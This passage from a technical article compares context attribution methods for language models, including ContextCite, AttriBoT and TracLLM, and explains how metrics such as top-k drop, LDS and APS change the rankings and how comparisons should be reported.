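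The metric used to evaluate AttriBoT matches the method even more closely. Liu and colleagues treated the exact leave-one-out scores of a model with about 70 billion parameters as the ground truth. They graded each method, including ContextCite, by the average precision of its ranking in recovering the sources with unusually high scores. In the bridge context, only s3, the designer sentence, has a high leave-one-out score. The Shapley value ranks s3 third, behind the two date sentences, so a method that computed Shapley values exactly would still have an average precision of 1/3.

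This is a reasonable test for a method built to approximate leave-one-out. But Liu and colleagues' finding that AttriBoT can match ContextCite's faithfulness with far less computation applies only to faithfulness measured this way. They also compared the rankings with the human annotations in Hotpot QA, where AttriBoT could run 300 times faster with a 10% fall in mean average precision. Its shortcuts reduced agreement with the annotations less than they reduced agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores. So the metric affects how harmful an approximation appears, as well as which method ranks first.

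### Drops that exact leave-one-out rules out

If AttriBoT computed exact leave-one-out scores, no method could beat it on the top-1 drop. With Llama-3-8B, however, ContextCite beats it on three datasets:

| Dataset | ContextCite, top-1 | AttriBoT, top-1 | AttriBoT, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 64.23 | 38.94 | 51.57 |
| Hotpot QA | 41.66 | 23.29 | 31.75 |
| CNN DailyMail | 52.79 | 52.48 | 141.15 |

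The difference on CNN DailyMail is under 1%, and approximation error could easily produce it. The other two differences are much larger. They can't be sampling noise if Trinh and colleagues used the full validation sets they list, which have 5,077 and 7,410 questions. Redundancy can't explain them either, because the limit holds with or without copies.

AttriBoT's shortcuts introduce some error. Reusing stored computation changes the scores only through rounding, but replacing the large model with a smaller one is less exact. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Hotpot QA, scores from small Llama models had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. When they used the 8-billion-parameter model to discard unimportant sources, its ten highest-ranked sources included 85% of the ones they were looking for. Scoring paragraphs before sentences can also add error, because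 a paragraph's score may differ from the sum of its sentences' scores, though the two had a correlation of 0.97.

Errors of this size might lower the top-1 drop somewhat, but it would take much larger errors to explain the TyDi QA result, where removing AttriBoT's top five sources together has a smaller effect than removing ContextCite's top source alone. AttriBoT would have to leave the most important source out of its top five for a large share of the questions, and mainly on this model, because on Qwen3-32B its top-1 drop for the same dataset is slightly larger than ContextCite's (41.05 against 40.89).

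A difference in set-up is more likely, and the results table contains a strong hint of one. The next table shows each method's top-5 drop on Qwen3-8B divided by its top-5 drop on Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | ContextCite | AttriBoT | TracLLM | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 0.95 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Hotpot QA | 1.06 | 3.98 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
| CNN DailyMail | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
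| MS MARCO | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Natural Questions | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 2.74 |

On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, changing the model multiplies all four methods' drops by about the same factor. We would expect this if the methods all explained the same answers and one model wrote longer answers, since a drop summed over tokens grows with length. On the first three datasets, the drops of AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley still rise together, by a factor of two to four, but ContextCite's hardly change.

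The simplest explanation is that the ContextCite results for these three datasets came from different answers. Its code might have generated its own responses with a different prompt or length limit. A different sample of questions or a different way of averaging could have a similar effect. These differences would not be obvious from the LDS, because it compares rankings within each answer and ignores the size of the drops.

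Trinh and colleagues don't discuss the anomaly. They also don't state the unit of the drop, the number of ablations ContextCite used, or which of AttriBoT's shortcuts they applied. They describe AttriBoT only with the exact leave-one-out formula, which makes the Llama results harder to explain as approximation error.

If this diagnosis is right, ContextCite's drops can't be compared with those of the other methods in six of the 15 settings (three datasets for each of the two smaller models). These six include the TyDi QA example at the start of this section, so ContextCite's last place there may have little to do with the choice of metric. The same problem would explain the largest reversals in the other direction. On Hotpot QA with Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT's top-1 drop is twice ContextCite's, while their LDS values are 0.85 and 0.87, respectively.

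The rankings are more consistent across the other nine settings. AttriBoT has the largest top-1 drop in all nine, as theory predicts for a good approximation to leave-one-out. ContextCite has the highest LDS in all nine and the largest top-3 drop in eight. It also has the largest top-5 drop in seven and ties with TracLLM in another. The method with the largest drop therefore changes between $k=1$ and $k=3$, much as it did between $k=1$ and $k=2$ for the bridge.

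The margins in these nine settings are mostly small. At $k=1$, AttriBoT leads ContextCite by about 5% or less in eight settings and by 15% in the ninth. In the eight settings where ContextCite leads at $k=3$, it is 2% to 9% ahead of the next method. The change of winner between $k=1$ and $k=3$ is consistent enough to believe, but someone choosing between these two methods could reasonably give more weight to how many model runs each needs.

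### Tests that favour TracLLM

TracLLM has the third-highest LDS in every setting, but it has the highest APS in six of the nine combinations of model and $k$. APS combines accuracy-based attribution quality with the stability of the ranking after fine-tuning. Averaged over all nine combinations, TracLLM's APS is 0.44, compared with 0.40 for ContextCite, 0.37 for AttriBoT and 0.34 for TokenShapley. Trinh and colleagues conclude that metrics based on likelihood don't fully capture how well a method finds the evidence needed for a correct answer.

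That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it, because the data changed along with the metric. The APS values come from multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages each, while the top-k drops and LDS come from summaries and answers on five other datasets. TracLLM might also have done better than ContextCite on the cybersecurity questions by the top-k drop or LDS. Computing all the metrics on the same questions would settle this.

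APS also favours certain operations, because it includes utility, which tests the top-ranked passages alone, and removal impact, which tests the context without them. In Trinh and colleagues' implementation, TracLLM gives a source or group of sources $S$ the score

$$\max\bigl(2 \cdot \text{LOO}(S),\ \text{STC}(S)\bigr)$$

where LOO is the leave-one-out score and STC is the single text contribution, measured here as the rise in log-probability over an empty context. The two terms correspond to removal impact and utility. For Qwen3-8B at $k=1$, TracLLM's utility is 0.86, against 0.53 for ContextCite and 0.51 for AttriBoT, neither of which tests sources on their own. Its lead on removal impact is smaller (0.44, against 0.21 and 0.33).

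The formula also helps explain why TracLLM found more planted texts than ContextCite in all six of Wang and colleagues' main tests. In the bridge context, it gives each date sentence a score of $\ln(0.40/0.04) = 2.30$, the designer sentence $2 \times 0.69 = 1.39$, and the flood sentence 0. If the date sentences were two planted copies, TracLLM would have perfect precision at $k=1$ but a top-1 drop of 0.

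ContextCite would probably also rank two copies highly. Its scores shrink quickly with more copies, such as the five that Wang and colleagues planted, whereas single text contribution gives each copy the full effect. The planted-source and LDS results are therefore compatible. TracLLM is better at finding texts that can each produce the answer alone, while ContextCite is better at predicting what happens when a random half of the context is missing.

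### Each paper's own test

ContextCite is a common baseline, so its results across papers show how much the evaluation matters. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) also compares against it, and reports that ContextCite with 32 ablations was less accurate than the paper's new method, ARC-JSD. ARC-JSD is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

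| Method introduced | Main test | ContextCite's result |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Top-k drop and LDS | Matched or beat all baselines |
| AttriBoT | Recovery of leave-one-out outliers | Needed far more computation for equal faithfulness |
| TracLLM | Finding planted texts | Behind TracLLM |
| CAMAB | Top-k drop with 40 runs | Behind CAMAB and SHAP |
| ARC-JSD | Attribution accuracy | Behind ARC-JSD with 32 ablations |

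In every row, the new method did best in its own paper. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers usually design a method for a particular purpose and then test it for that purpose. They also tend to know their own method's settings better than those of the baselines, so a lead that appears only in the paper introducing a method is weaker evidence than one an independent group has reproduced.

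The number of model runs can also change the ranking. Pan and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentence on Hotpot QA and compared the regenerated answers by BERTScore, where lower is better. ContextCite did better than SHAP with 20 runs per answer (0.605 against 0.668), but SHAP did better with 40 (0.562 against 0.601) and by a wider margin with 60 (0.527 against 0.598).

This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues found larger log-probability drops with SHAP than with ContextCite, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the opposite. The explanation is incomplete, because SHAP was already ahead on CNN DailyMail with 20 runs, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found ContextCite ahead with larger numbers of ablations.

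CAMAB's lead over SHAP on Hotpot QA is more convincing because it holds on three different tests. With 40 runs, removing CAMAB's top sentence caused a larger drop in log-probability and a larger change in the regenerated answer than removing SHAP's. Pan and colleagues also checked, on 200 questions, how often each method's top sentence was one that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. This was the case for 78% of the questions with CAMAB, 68% with SHAP and 5.5% with a random ranking.

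Human labels have different weaknesses from the two removal tests, so a single flaw is less likely to have produced all three results. Pan and colleagues left ContextCite out of the comparison with human labels.

### Disagreement among metrics in other fields

Studies of explanations for other kinds of models have found similar disagreements. *DocXEval* (2026) evaluates explanations for models that classify documents containing both text and images, or answer questions about them. It ranks explanation methods by several measures of faithfulness and computes the rank correlation between each pair of measures across all its datasets, models and settings.

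One of the measures, sensitivity-n, is similar to LDS. It compares the summed scores of random sets of inputs with the effect of removing them. Its rankings correlated moderately (about 0.5 to 0.65) with those of other measures. Two measures did not correlate with the rest. One was monotonicity, which tests whether adding inputs in order of importance keeps raising the output. These correlations are lower than the averages of 0.67 to 0.81 in the comparison of context attribution methods, but *DocXEval* covers a wider variety of measures. The top-k drop and LDS both remove text and measure the probability of the same answer, so we should expect them to agree more than measures that use different operations.

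*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score the inputs behind a single prediction, cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues. They found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. Some measures also depended strongly on undocumented settings. The survey recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

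### How to report a comparison

A report on attribution methods should first state what the scores are meant to measure, because this determines which errors matter. The evaluator can then choose at least two tests with different weaknesses. The top-k drop and LDS make a poor pair on their own, since both can miss a source that has copies or that repeats what the model already knows. The table shows some better pairs.

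| Purpose of the scores | First test | Second test | What the second test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what led to an answer | Top-k drop | Probability of the answer with only the top k sources | Credit for a source that has copies |
| Predicting the effect of edits | LDS at several removal rates | Prediction error on new ablations | A check on the size of the effects |
| Finding injected instructions | Precision and recall on reworded plants | Rate of the injected answer after removing the top k | A check that the labelled text mattered |
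| Showing readers evidence | Human labels with every copy marked | Answer accuracy from the selected sources alone | A check that the sources are enough together |

Testing several amounts of removed text gives a curve. Huang and Chan point out that this curve can also show whether a method finds a small set of sources that is enough for the answer or a broader set that covers most of the relevant evidence.

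Every comparison should include a random ranking and exact leave-one-out. On TyDi QA with Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley's top-5 drop was 95% of the best method's, although its LDS was only 0.56. Five sources may have made up so much of the context that removing five at random would also have caused a large drop. Trinh and colleagues include no random baseline, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

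Exact leave-one-out can reveal errors in the set-up. If any method beats it at $k=1$, the scores and the test must differ in some way, such as using different answers or removing text differently. Removing the entire context is another check, and it takes only one run per answer. Every method has then removed the same text, so the drop must be the same for all of them. If the ContextCite results described above came from different answers, this check would probably have exposed the problem.

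The report should also give an interval for the difference between two methods. The simplest way is to calculate the difference $\delta_i$ in their drops for each of the $n$ contexts, after averaging over the statements in each answer. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\bar{\delta} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On Natural Questions with Qwen3-32B, the average top-5 drop over 1,000 questions is 51.50 for ContextCite and 51.31 for TracLLM. The interval around this difference of 0.19 would exclude zero only if $s$, the standard deviation of the per-context differences, were below about 3.1, which seems unlikely when the drops average more than 50. Using the difference for each context also removes the variation caused by some answers depending on their context more than others.

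Finally, it is important to report results separately for redundant sources and for answers the model already knows. The two baselines make a rough sorting possible without any more runs. Let $D$ be the drop after removing the whole context, and let $\tau_i$ be the exact leave-one-out scores. If $D$ is close to zero, the context made little difference, and the answer belongs with those the model could have given from memory. For the rest, the evaluator can calculate

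$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \tau_i$$

If the sources' effects are additive, $S$ is 1. Duplicate sources lower $S$, because their separate scores miss the effect of removing them together. Sources that depend on each other raise it, because each one's score includes their joint effect.

| Example | D | Sum of leave-one-out scores | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge question | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
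| Heron question | 4.50 | 5.60 | 1.24 |
| Bridge question, informed model | 0.05 | not needed | set aside |

This sorting can miss copies when an answer also depends on sources that only work together, because the two effects may cancel out. A value of $S$ near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that there are no copies, though a low $S$ is a reason to look for them. Comparing methods separately on answers with low and high $S$ would still show whether one method leads only when each fact appears once.
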